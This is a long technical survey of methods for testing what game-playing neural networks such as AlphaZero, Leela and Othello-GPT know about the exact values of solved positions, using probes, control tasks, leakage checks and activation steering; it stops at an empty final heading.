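A network can choose the correct move even when its value estimates are wrong, because the choice depends only on their order. If it estimates 0.02 for a winning move and 0.01 for a drawing move, it chooses the win, although the first estimate is 0.98 below the true value of 1.

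When the policy head chooses the move, a mistake doesn't show whether the value head is wrong. In the Nim position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, Zhou and Riis found that the policy head gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to taking eight counters from the largest heap, which loses. The value head rated the position after that move at −0.99, which is almost exactly right. The search still failed to find the winning move. Its visit shares imply that it tried the winning move only once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4.2 million.

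Zhou and Riis found a similar disagreement in Leela on a chess position they built to resemble a small game of Nim. The policy head gave 50.4 per cent to a losing pawn move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one. The value head gave −0.63 after the losing move and 0.81 after the winning move, and the search switched to the winning move after searching three positions. A count of the policy head's mistakes would include this position, although the value head ranked the two moves correctly.

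The number of correct moves in a position also affects the error count. If nine of ten legal moves preserve a win, a random choice is right 90 per cent of the time. Leela's weak network, after only 60 updates, chose correctly in 91 per cent of KQkr positions, which suggests that many of these positions offer several correct moves. A random player's error rate on the same positions would make the counts easier to interpret.

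These counts never include lost positions, so a value head could rate all of them as draws without adding any mistakes when the policy head chooses the moves. Detecting this requires measuring value error directly, as Boige and colleagues did.

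## How is a probe trained on exact labels and checked?

Counting mistakes and measuring value error test what a network outputs. A probe tests the layers before the output, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose positions and get the exact value of each from a tablebase or a solver.
2. Divide the positions into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Run the network on every position and record the activations after each layer.
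4. For each layer, fit a linear classifier on the training set that predicts "win", "draw" or "loss" from the activations. Use the validation set to choose its settings.
5. Score each classifier on the test set and plot the scores by layer, with the raw board as layer 0.

McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions to train most of their chess probes, and 30,000 each for validation and testing. They repeated the procedure at many points in AlphaZero's training.

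### What a linear probe can and cannot read

A linear probe gives each label $k$ a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations $h$ plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

If the scores are 2 for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, the probabilities are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent.

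A probe with three labels has 49,155 parameters when it reads all 16,384 activations in a layer of AlphaZero. With only 10,000 training positions, it can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random, so its accuracy on those positions is not evidence that the layer encodes the labels. To limit this overfitting, McGrath and colleagues penalised the probe for the total size of its weights, which sets most of them to zero. This penalty can make the probe miss information that is spread over the board. For example, if a layer marks a queen that can be captured at whichever square the queen occupies, a probe with few nonzero weights may cover only the squares where this happens most often.

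A deeper probe first passes the activations through its own hidden layer. If that layer is large enough, the deeper probe can represent everything a linear probe can, and much more. However, a linear probe's success is easier to interpret, because it means that one fixed weighted sum of the activations is enough to predict each label, and the network's later layers also start by computing weighted sums.

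A linear probe cannot reliably detect some simple facts. Suppose one activation records whether the player to move is winning, another records whether that player is White, and there are no draws. White is winning when both are true or both are false, but no weighted sum of the two activations separates the positions White is winning from those White is losing. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe is right 75 per cent of the time, while a probe with a hidden layer can always be right. Labels should therefore usually be defined relative to the player to move, especially for AlphaZero, whose input always shows the board from that player's side.

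*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives an example from Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves. A linear probe trained to label each square "black", "white" or "empty" was right 74 per cent of the time, and a deeper probe 89 per cent. When the labels were changed to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", as seen by the player to move, the linear probe was right 99 per cent of the time.

### Why 98 per cent accuracy can be a poor result

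A sample of 10,000 from the KQkr positions that Haque and colleagues tested would contain about 340 draws and 9,660 wins. The table compares three classifiers on such a sample:

| Classifier | Draws found | Wins wrongly called draws | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "win" | 0 | 0 | 96.6% | 50.0% |
| Probe A | 170 | 30 | 98.0% | 74.8% |
| Probe B | 306 | 483 | 94.8% | 92.5% |

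Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers for each label, averaged over the labels. Probe A recognises half the draws and 99.7 per cent of the wins, so its balanced accuracy is about 75 per cent. Its ordinary accuracy is only 1.4 points above that of a classifier that ignores the position and always answers "win". Probe B has lower ordinary accuracy than that classifier, but it separates wins from draws much better.

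Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how often a given prediction is wrong. Wins are so much more common than draws that 61 per cent of Probe B's "draw" predictions are wrong, so it is best to publish the counts themselves. Having few examples of a label also makes balanced accuracy less certain. With 340 draws, Probe A's balanced accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a difference of one point between two layers may be chance.

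The imbalance also affects training, because a probe can reduce its average error most by getting the wins right. The researcher can give each draw about 28 times the weight of a win, or train on equal numbers of both. McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers for their yes-or-no labels. The full KQkr set has about 54,000 draws, enough for a balanced set of more than 100,000 positions.

### How test positions leak into the training set

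A test score is informative only if the test positions are really new to the probe. A random split of board-game positions often doesn't ensure this.

A random split can put equivalent copies of test positions into the training set. Rotating or reflecting the board does not change the exact value of a pawnless chess endgame, so most positions come in sets of eight. If a random 80 per cent of a complete table goes into training, only about one in 78,000 test positions from these sets has no copy there. With pawns on the board, only the left-right reflection preserves the value, and the same is true of Connect Four. Tromp's Connect Four dataset contains every eligible position after eight plies, so the same split would put the mirror image of about 80 per cent of the test positions into training. Researchers can avoid this by keeping one position from each set, as Haque and colleagues did,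 or by keeping all members of a set on the same side of the split.

Different move orders can also produce the same board. In Connect Four, the first player can play in the left-hand column and then the right-hand one, or the reverse, with the same reply in between. Comparing the network's complete inputs can miss these duplicates, because AlphaZero's input includes earlier boards and move counters. McGrath and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing each position's text in standard chess notation. The full notation also includes move counters, so if it is used, the same board at move 20 and at move 22 counts as two positions. A safer comparison uses only the board, the player to move and any special rights, such as castling.

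Near-identical positions are the hardest to keep from appearing in both the training and test sets. Successive positions in a game differ by one move and usually have the same winner, so all positions from a game should go to the same side of the split. Garg used 60 per cent of the Othello games to fit the probes, 20 per cent to choose the layer, and 20 per cent for the final test. Choosing the layer on separate games also matters, because the best of twenty test scores is partly luck. McGrath and colleagues split by position, but they drew about 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, so near-identical positions were probably uncommon.

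Tablebase positions do not come from games, so they cannot be split into training and test sets by game. The researcher can instead hold out certain combinations of squares, such as particular placements of Black's king and rook, together with their mirror images. Holding out every position with the king on a given square would be too strict, because a linear probe cannot learn a weight for a square the king never occupies in the training data.

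Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, measured how much leakage can matter. One task was to add a queen to a partly filled board so that the player could still complete it with no queen attacking another. A simple rule that copied the move from the most similar training board was right 96.8 per cent of the time on families of solutions used in training. Its accuracy fell to 62.3 per cent on families held out together with their rotations and reflections, below the 71.2 per cent for choosing a random unattacked square. Their trained network's lead over random choice hardly changed, going from 15.5 to 14.0 percentage points.

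The same rule can check a probe's test set by giving each test position the exact label of the most similar training position. If the rule predicts the labels nearly as well as the probe does, information may be leaking between the training and test sets, or the labels may be easy to predict from the board. For Connect Four, Razlighi and colleagues removed mirror images within and between the sets and used at most one position per game in each evaluation set.

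### What each control rules out

Even without leakage, a probe's high score can have several causes. Each control in the table removes something the trained network was supposed to contribute, and the remaining score shows how much of the original score came from other causes.

| Control | What it means if the control does as well as the probe |
|---|---|
| Same probe on the raw board | The label was already easy to read from the input |
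| Same probe on an untrained network of the same design | Random layers are enough, and learning is not needed |
| Classifier using simple features, such as material | The probe may be detecting only those features |
| Same probe on a control task with random labels | The probe can do well by memorising |

The raw board alone is too weak a baseline, because even an untrained layer gives the probe more than twice as many numbers to combine as the 7,616 in AlphaZero's input. Random combinations of the input can be useful. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained linear probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Accuracy was 96.6 per cent on the second layer of a trained language network and 96.3 per cent on an untrained one.

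Simple features need a classifier of their own. In KQkr, these might include the distance between the kings, whether a king is in check, and whether a player can take a piece for free. Garg calls the score from such features the floor and the best possible score the ceiling, and measures how much of the gap the probe closes:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

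With exact labels, the maximum balanced accuracy is 100 per cent, because the position determines its value. If simple features give 70 per cent and the probe gives 85 per cent, the probe closes half the gap between the simple features and the maximum.

Comparing a probe's accuracy with a floor can reverse the conclusion drawn from it. In Othello-GPT, Garg's simple features recorded who had placed each disc and when, but ignored the flips that later change its colour. They predicted whether a square was black, white or empty with 80 per cent accuracy, so the linear probe's 74 per cent was no evidence that the network tracked flips. When discs were labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of by colour, the floor was 81 per cent and the probe closed 92 per cent of the gap. These results depend on the features chosen, because a better set would raise the floor.

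### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred. Because the labels were random, a probe could predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

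| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by only 0.1 points on the real task but by 21.6 on the random one, so the probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence about the network. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units recovered much of the selectivity and barely lowered accuracy.

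The method has to be adapted for chess because it relies on words recurring across the training and test sets, and positions don't recur once duplicates are removed. If every position gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new positions, however well it memorises. The random label has to be assigned to something that appears in both sets, such as the placement of the two kings. All KQkr positions with the same king placement would then share a random label, wherever the queen and rook stand, and draws would be as common among the random labels as in the real data.

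Separate random labels also show what scores chance can produce. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), which probes language models for properties of game boards, compares its results with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the shuffled-label probes averaged 0.50 but reached 0.61 in one case, so a single score of 0.6 in that study would have been weak evidence.

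Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, used a different control for Hex. They kept the real labels but rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which preserves the number of stones but destroys the connections between them. They subtracted the probe's accuracy on the network's activations for these boards from its accuracy on those for the real boards. A linear probe on the raw board would do equally well before and after the rearrangement, because its weights can be rearranged to match. The difference therefore reflects how the network processes real Hex patterns, although the activations for the rearranged boards may also be less useful because such boards are unlike any in the network's training.

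Sources disagree about how much selectivity proves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a high control score need not come from the probe alone, because some activations make it easier to identify the word. Its own probing method scored 74.5 per cent on a control task, which made it look unselective, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

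Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers supports the objection. Their linear probe was less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), probably because individual words were harder to identify from the second layer. In a chess network, selectivity could also rise with depth because later layers keep less detail about where the pieces stand, even if the exact value becomes no easier to read. Plotting the real and control accuracies separately shows when this happens.

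### When counting pieces is enough

Mixing endgames can make a probe's task trivial. Suppose a test set has 5,000 KRk positions and 5,000 with king and bishop against king, all with White to move. White wins every position in the first group and none in the second, because a king and bishop cannot force checkmate. A probe can therefore score 100 per cent just by detecting a white rook. McGrath and colleagues could read piece counts from the input as well as from every layer, so such a probe needs nothing that the network computed.

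Balanced accuracy does not reveal the problem, because both labels are equally common. The problem also arises when the endgames are less one-sided. If White wins 90 per cent of the positions in one endgame and 20 per cent in another, with the rest drawn, guessing each endgame's usual result is right 85 per cent of the time.

Testing one endgame at a time removes this shortcut. If a researcher has to mix endgames, two controls from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) can help. That paper probes steps in a language model's reasoning, and a probe could use a step's place in the chain as a shortcut. One control gives all steps at the same place a single random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among them. In chess, the second control would shuffle wins and draws within each endgame. A probe can still learn from the shuffled labels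 which endgames are usually won, so any advantage on the real labels must come from telling apart positions in the same endgame.

A single endgame can still be easy. In KRk with Black to move, for example, finding the draws only requires spotting stalemates and undefended rooks that Black can capture.

Pairs of positions that differ only in the player to move, such as the king-and-pawn pair described earlier, are a harder test because material and piece placement cannot distinguish them. In that pair, White wins if Black is to move and draws otherwise. If every pair followed this pattern, a probe could get every answer right from the turn alone. Adding an equal number of pairs where White wins only when White is to move prevents this.

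A linear probe on a raw board that marks the turn separately can't classify all of such a mixed set correctly. Changing the turn always shifts the probe's score for "White wins" relative to "draw" by the same amount in the same direction. The two kinds of pairs require shifts in opposite directions, so the probe can classify both positions correctly in only one kind of pair. If a linear probe succeeds on both kinds at some layer, that layer must already combine the turn with the placement of the pieces. The argument applies less well to AlphaZero's input, because turning the board for Black also changes which squares the pieces occupy.

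### Finding more than the network's own estimate

A probe's success is least surprising at the last shared layer, because AlphaZero's value head calculates its estimate from that layer's activations. If the estimate is accurate, the activations must contain the information, and the probe may simply reproduce what the value head does. Earlier layers are more informative, because a rise in the probe's performance from one layer to the next shows where the exact value becomes easier to read. Some information may also become harder to read in later layers, as McGrath and colleagues found for several chess concepts.

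A layer's activations may contain information about $V^*$ that the network's value output does not. Training one probe on the activations and another on the value output, then subtracting their scores, can miss this information. Suppose wins and draws are equally common, the value output determines the result in 90 per cent of positions, and the layer contains information about only the other 10 per cent. With random guesses for the rest, the value-output probe scores 95 per cent and the activation probe 55 per cent. Subtracting suggests that the layer adds nothing, but a probe trained on both would score 100 per cent.

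Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the first source of information to both probes. With the value output $v$ as that source, the gain from a layer's activations $h$ is

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(v, h) - \text{score}(v).$$

In the example, the gain is 5 points. A gain of zero would mean that the probe had found no information beyond the value output. A positive gain is plausible because the value head learns from self-play results.

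For a fair comparison, the first probe must be able to make full use of the value output $v$. For Leela, $v$ should include the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. If a network outputs only one number, a linear probe can divide its range into at most one interval per label. Those intervals are not enough if the network rates many exact draws above some exact wins, and the second probe might then do better merely by using the same estimate more flexibly. Dividing the range into, say, twenty bands and giving each its own weights avoids most of this problem.

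The gain could also come from information that is easy to read from the board. Adding the raw board $x$ to both probes gives a stricter test:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(v, x, h) - \text{score}(v, x).$$

Repeating the comparison with activations from an untrained network shows whether learned layers are needed. Garg made a similar comparison for Othello-GPT, using the simple features in place of $v$ and $x$. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.1 points for the labels "black" and "white" but raised it by 18 points for "mine" and "theirs".

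Another version of the test compares positions with nearly the same value output but different exact values. The winning and drawing moves in Leela's pawn race, described earlier, lead to such a pair. With thousands of such positions, half of them wins and half draws within each narrow band of outputs, the value output would barely help to tell wins from draws. A probe that still beat the raw-board and untrained controls would have found information about $V^*$ that the value head did not express.

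A strong network may make too few errors for this test. If the value head is already right 99 per cent of the time, an improvement to 99.3 per cent removes 30 per cent of the errors but affects only three positions in a thousand. Weaker networks, and endgames in which the value head often errs, provide more positions for the test.

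## What have probes found in networks for solved games, and do the networks use it?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that trains a probe to predict tablebase or solver values from a game-playing network's activations. In the two closest experiments, the labels are Hex patterns with known consequences and categories of tic-tac-toe positions that depend partly on the positions' exact values. Several chess studies provide more evidence about whether networks use the information they encode, because they change a network's training data or activations and measure the effect on its output.

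### Nine Hex patterns

Lovering and colleagues probed AlphaZero-style networks that Andy Jones had trained to play Hex on a 9 × 9 board. Their main network has eight layers of 512 neurons, and its search uses 64 simulations per move. Playing Black without the swap rule, it beat MoHex in 92 per cent of games. Black moves first and can force a win from the empty board, so in every game the network lost, it made at least one move that turned a won position into a lost one.

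The labels were nine patterns from guides for Hex players:

| Group | Patterns | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | bridge, crescent, trapezoid, span | the owner can connect the stones even if the opponent moves first |
| Edge | edge template | the owner can connect a stone to a side |
| Ladder | bottleneck, escape | a bottleneck helps the defender, an escape helps the attacker |
| Useless cells | dead cell, captured cell | neither player gains by playing there |

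In a ladder, the attacker keeps threatening to reach a side and the defender keeps blocking, so two rows of stones grow along the edge. An escape is an attacking stone already in the ladder's path that lets the attacker reach the side.

Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards for each pattern. Some contained the pattern and random opposing stones, while the others had the pattern's own stones in random places. They made two versions of each set. The "long-term" version left the pattern on its own, and the "short-term" version connected it to the sides of the board, so that completing it would win the game. They then trained a linear probe to predict from one layer's activations whether the board contained the pattern.

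These labels are not exact values, because a long-term bridge guarantees only a local connection and either player may be winning the game. If chains join a bridge to both of Black's sides, the position is a win for Black. But the label "no bridge" does not mean that Black is losing, because Black may have another way to win. A probe could therefore get every label right and still reveal little about the exact value of many boards.

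Selectivity was high for the short-term patterns and slightly lower for the long-term ones. The control was the same probe on boards with rearranged cells. The probes detected the two ladder patterns easily, but with low selectivity. Lovering and colleagues suggest that ladders have fewer possible arrangements because they occur along the edges. Dead and captured cells also scored lower than the other patterns.

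### Can the network play the patterns?

To test whether the network uses each pattern, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per pattern on which the outcome of the game depends on that pattern. In the bridge test, chains connect both players to their sides, and only the bridge is undecided. White plays in one of the bridge's two empty cells, and Black has to take the other or lose. By the end of training, the network could win with all seven patterns that help a player connect or defend.

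The tests for dead and captured cells checked whether the network ever filled such a cell while playing on against itself, and it did in about 25 per cent of them. The network may still have judged correctly who was winning, because a player with a secure connection can waste a move and still win. From one position where three bridges guaranteed the win, the network took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. A solver could check whether any of the wasted moves turned a win into a loss.

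Passing a test is also weak evidence that the network uses a representation of the pattern. In the bridge test, Black's correct reply completes the winning chain, so a search can find it by looking one move ahead. Lovering and colleagues point out that a general tendency to interrupt a chain that is about to win could explain success on all the positive patterns.

Probes detected long-term patterns best in the middle layers and short-term patterns best in the last ones. Networks with two and four layers showed the same order. Lovering and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Short-term patterns may depend on more of the board and so need more layers to compute, or they may appear closer to the output because they matter more directly for the next move. The behavioural tests used connected patterns, which correspond to the short-term boards, so they do not show whether the information about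 long-term patterns in the middle layers affects any move.

Test results began to improve about halfway through training, first for the network with search and later for the policy head alone. Probe accuracy began to rise after the first of these improvements, and both measures levelled off near the end. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search found the patterns and the network learned them as its policy head was trained to match the search.

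Another measurement by Lovering and colleagues fits this account. The input does not indicate which cells are neighbours, so the network has to learn this. The first layer's weights began to reflect the layout of the board only after the test results had started to improve. But this order depends on how one defines an improvement. Lovering and colleagues counted a 5 per cent increase over the starting value as an improvement, and the starting values are not comparable, because a yes-or-no probe can get half its answers right by guessing, while the share of tests passed can start near zero.

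They did not change any activations or check whether the network failed on the same boards as the probe. Their results show that the information and the skill both exist by the end of training, but not that one depends on the other.

### Tic-tac-toe positions in language models

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, a paper from October 2026, comes closer to using exact values as labels. It studies tic-tac-toe, which has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can search each one to the end of the game. Three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, read a description of the board and write out a move. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for choosing a best move. The strongest model, a version of Qwen2.5, raised its share of best moves from 8.0 to 75.6 per cent.

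The label closest to the exact value is called "strategic situation". Unfinished positions fall into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed win | the player to move can force a win | +1 |
| Must block | no forced win, and the opponent threatens to complete a line | 0 or −1 |
| Draw | a draw with no immediate threat | 0 |
| To play | a forced loss with no immediate threat | −1 |

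"Must block" combines draws and losses, so even a perfect probe for these categories would not give the exact value of every position.

The paper scores its probes by AUC, the probability that a probe rates a random position in a given category above a random position outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linear probe for strategic situation scored 0.686 before reinforcement learning and 0.684 after it. A probe with a hidden layer scored 0.75 before and 0.73 after. The model was far better at choosing moves after reinforcement learning, but neither score rose. Probes for whose turn it was and for the stage of the game scored 1.000 before and after.

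Even the score of 0.68 may not reflect any evaluation of the position. The stage of the game partly predicts the category, since every tic-tac-toe position with fewer than two marks is a draw, and a player needs two marks on the board to threaten to complete a line. On the other hand, the probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. If the model computes who is winning while it writes, these probes would miss it.

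The paper also tests whether the model uses what the probes found, through activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. It uses 100 pairs of boards that differ in the position of one of the opponent's marks and have different best moves. Without patching, the model played the other board's best move in 10 of the 100 cases. It did so in 66 cases after the researchers copied the activations at the answer position in layer 25 of 28. Activations from an unrelated board led the model to play that board's best move in only 12 cases, and patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

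This shows that the information deciding the move is present at the answer position by layer 25. That information may just be the move the model has already chosen, so the experiment does not show that the model used the strategic situation to choose it.

### The experiment nobody has published

Studies of game-playing networks have used exact values and probes separately. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for human chess concepts. Haque and colleagues, Boige and colleagues, and *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* compared networks against exact values but appear not to have trained probes.

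Connect Four would be an easy place to start, because Pons's solver, at a tenth of a second per position, could label 100,000 positions in under three hours. The networks of Boige and colleagues would provide a useful comparison, since AVI trains towards the exact value and AlphaZero towards the self-play value. If the same probe read the exact value equally well from both networks, but AlphaZero's value output was less accurate, AlphaZero's larger error would come from how its value head uses the information, not from a lack of it. In Hex, researchers could keep the boards of Lovering and colleagues and replace the pattern labels with a solver's results wherever the solver is fast enough.

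### Removing or shifting a probe's direction

A linear probe that separates wins from draws defines a direction in the space of activations. If the probe has separate weights for each label, that direction is $w = w_{\text{win}} - w_{\text{draw}}$. A researcher can remove it from the activations $h$, or steer the network by adding some of it:

$$h_{\text{removed}} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

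After removal, $w \cdot h$ is zero for every position, so the probe can no longer distinguish wins from draws. The remaining layers run on the changed activations. If the network uses this direction to estimate the result, removal should make its value output worse at separating true wins from true draws, and steering a drawn position towards "win" should raise that output.

The effect on the chosen move is harder to predict. If steering raises the estimates for all next positions equally, a program that looks one move ahead still chooses the same move. To change the move, the researcher has to change the estimate for one next position without changing the others.

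Leela's pawn race, described earlier, would make a good test because the value head gave the winning pawn move a slightly lower value (0.105) than the drawing king move (0.146). Steering the network only on the position after the pawn move should raise that move's value. Once it passes 0.146, a program that picks the move with the higher value should switch to the winning move.

The policy head does not explicitly compare next positions, so a better way to test whether it uses information about the result is to copy that information between two similar positions with different correct moves.

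An effect from shifting activations along a probe's direction is convincing only if shifts of the same size in other directions do not produce it too. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* gives an example from a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that plays without search. The label was an absolute pin, in which a piece cannot leave a line without exposing its own king to check. A linear probe detected pins much better than the raw-board, untrained-network and random-label controls did, and shifting the activations along the pin direction changed the value output.

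However, another direction had a larger effect at the same size. It marked any position with a king and an attacking queen, rook or bishop on one line, whether or not there was a pin, and was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction. The network's recommended move also rarely changed. The evidence for the pin direction would have looked much stronger if it had been compared only with random directions. For exact values, a suitable comparison would be a direction for material or for whether a king is in check.

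Related properties can similarly mislead researchers who study a single part of a network. *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* describes an attention head, a component that passes information between squares, in the chess network Maia-3. Earlier causal tests suggested that the head detected knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, but more carefully designed probes showed that it mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

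*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also finds only a weak causal link between a probe and a network's predictions. The network predicts the next move from a list of moves, and the probe reads the current board from the network's activations. Training the two together hardly improved the network's ability to keep to legal moves. Choosing sequences that made the probe misread the board was also not an effective way to make the network predict illegal moves.

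### Probe accuracy and importance in Stockfish

A different way to test a concept's importance is to train the network again without it. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), did this with the network of Stockfish 15.1, one of the world's strongest chess programs. They trained six restricted versions, each on data without the positions that contained one particular concept. Each version then played 9,000 games against a network trained on all the data. The loss of playing strength, in Elo rating points, measured the concept's importance:

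| Concept left out of training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one player has two bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one player has two rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one player has two knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

They also trained three kinds of probe for each concept on a million positions from games on Lichess. Probe accuracy was almost the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although leaving out the bishop pair cost about twice as many rating points. Across the six concepts, accuracy was moderately correlated with importance. The correlation was stronger for the drop in accuracy between the full network and the network trained without the concept:

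| Probe | Accuracy alone | Drop compared with the restricted network | Drop compared with an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Small neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a linear probe's accuracy is an unreliable guide to a concept's importance, and they recommend more complex probes and comparison with a restricted network. Their conclusion is better supported than their recommendation. With only six concepts, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The correlations for accuracy alone fall short of that, and the data are too few to establish that one type of probe is better than another.

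The restricted networks also show that a successful probe may mean little. Probes for the less important concepts were about as accurate on a network that had never seen the concept in training as on the full network. This is plausible because concepts such as the knight pair are simple combinations of piece counts, which a chess network needs for many other purposes. A probe for exact values could succeed for a similar reason if the result depends mostly on material and king positions.

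Retraining a network without certain positions does not show whether the full network chooses moves using the information that the probe reads. The rating loss measures how much it helps to learn from those positions, and Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that the restricted networks may have missed other useful lessons from them. The method is also hard to apply to exact values, because every position has one and excluding them all would leave nothing to train on.

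### Solutions that disappear in the last layers

A network can also have the right move in its middle layers and choose another one at the end. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many such cases in a version of Leela with 15 transformer layers. They used the logit lens, which feeds a middle layer's activations to the network's own policy head to show which move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. Unlike a probe, the logit lens is not trained on labels.

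Sandmann and colleagues applied it to chess puzzles with one clearly best line of play. In some, which they call "forgotten puzzles", a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. With stricter criteria, they collected 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network played a quiet move instead.

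The network still solved 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles just before its last feed-forward step, which suggests that this step often overrides a developed solution. A middle layer might also favour the right move by luck, since earlier layers tend to prefer captures and checks and most of these solutions begin with one, but the high percentage makes luck a less likely explanation. Sandmann and colleagues also found the same signs of calculating future moves that *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reported for solved puzzles.

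In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy head's choice. A program that chose between those two moves by value would therefore nearly always have picked the solution. Whether the network uses the information depends on which output chooses the move.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the policy head's training targets, and it put an average of 93.1 per cent of its visits on the correct move, so the training targets did not favour the wrong moves either. They conclude that the network had learned to prefer safe play, which is sensible in ordinary games but fails in these unusual positions.

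To test this explanation, they steered the network using four concepts related to safety, such as threats by the opponent. For each concept, they estimated which change in the activations would make the policy head give it more or less weight. Shifting layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats worked best. On 10,000 general puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. The network solved 519 additional puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before. It also solved 71.7 per cent of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Shifting the activations in random directions had a much smaller effect.

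This is good evidence that the preference for safety affects the chosen move. It is weaker evidence that steering only recovered solutions the network had already found, because with the same change the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a general push towards attack would help with both kinds of puzzle.

The number of forgotten puzzles may overstate how many mistakes change the outcome, because the other moves in a puzzle are clearly worse than the solution but some may still win. In 45.6 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution ends in checkmate, so the position's exact value is a win, but the quiet move may have preserved that win too. Tablebases could check this for puzzles with few enough pieces.

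### When a failed intervention proves little

If changing a network's activations along a probe's direction has no effect, the network may not use the information, the probe may have found the wrong direction, or the network may have another copy of the information.

Othello-GPT shows how the choice of labels can lead to a poor direction. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, and inferred that the network had no simple linear representation of the board. Linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" do far better, as described earlier, and researchers changed the network's predicted moves by adding those directions to its activations. A "black" direction works poorly for this because a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "theirs" on the next. A direction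 for "White is winning" could fail for the same reason.

A probe trained on the right labels may still rely on activations that don't affect the output. Suppose the value head uses activation $a$, while activation $b$ predicts the exact value slightly better but has no effect on the output. The probe will give most of its weight to $b$. Steering along the probe's direction will then mostly change $b$ and leave the value output nearly the same, even though the network uses the information in $a$.

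Redundant copies can hide use as well. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are both 1 in a won position and 0 in a drawn one, and the output is

$$v = \min(1,\, a + b).$$

In a won position, setting either $a$ or $b$ alone to zero leaves $v$ at 1. It drops to 0 only when both are set to zero. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

One remedy is to remove a direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than the controls. But Pálsson and Björnsson cite language-model experiments in which later layers recovered part of a property after researchers removed it this way. They also cite evidence that such removal can damage other useful information, because a probe's direction often includes features that only correlate with its label. The more directions a researcher removes, the more important it is to compare the result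 with that of removing the same number of random directions.

A failed test is more informative if the same method works on information that the network certainly uses. In the tic-tac-toe study, the method failed on such information. The study's models write X's moves as the numbers 1 to 9 and O's as 10 to 18, so their output must depend on whose turn it is. After training on legal moves, the strongest model gave a legal move every time on ordinary prompts, so it must use the turn in some form. Yet steering along the direction that separates X's turns from O's, at six layers and several strengths, never switched the output from one range of numbers to the other. If a direction for the exact value also failed in the same model, that would not be good evidence that the model does not use information about who is winning.

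## Can exact labels tell a memorised table from a calculation?

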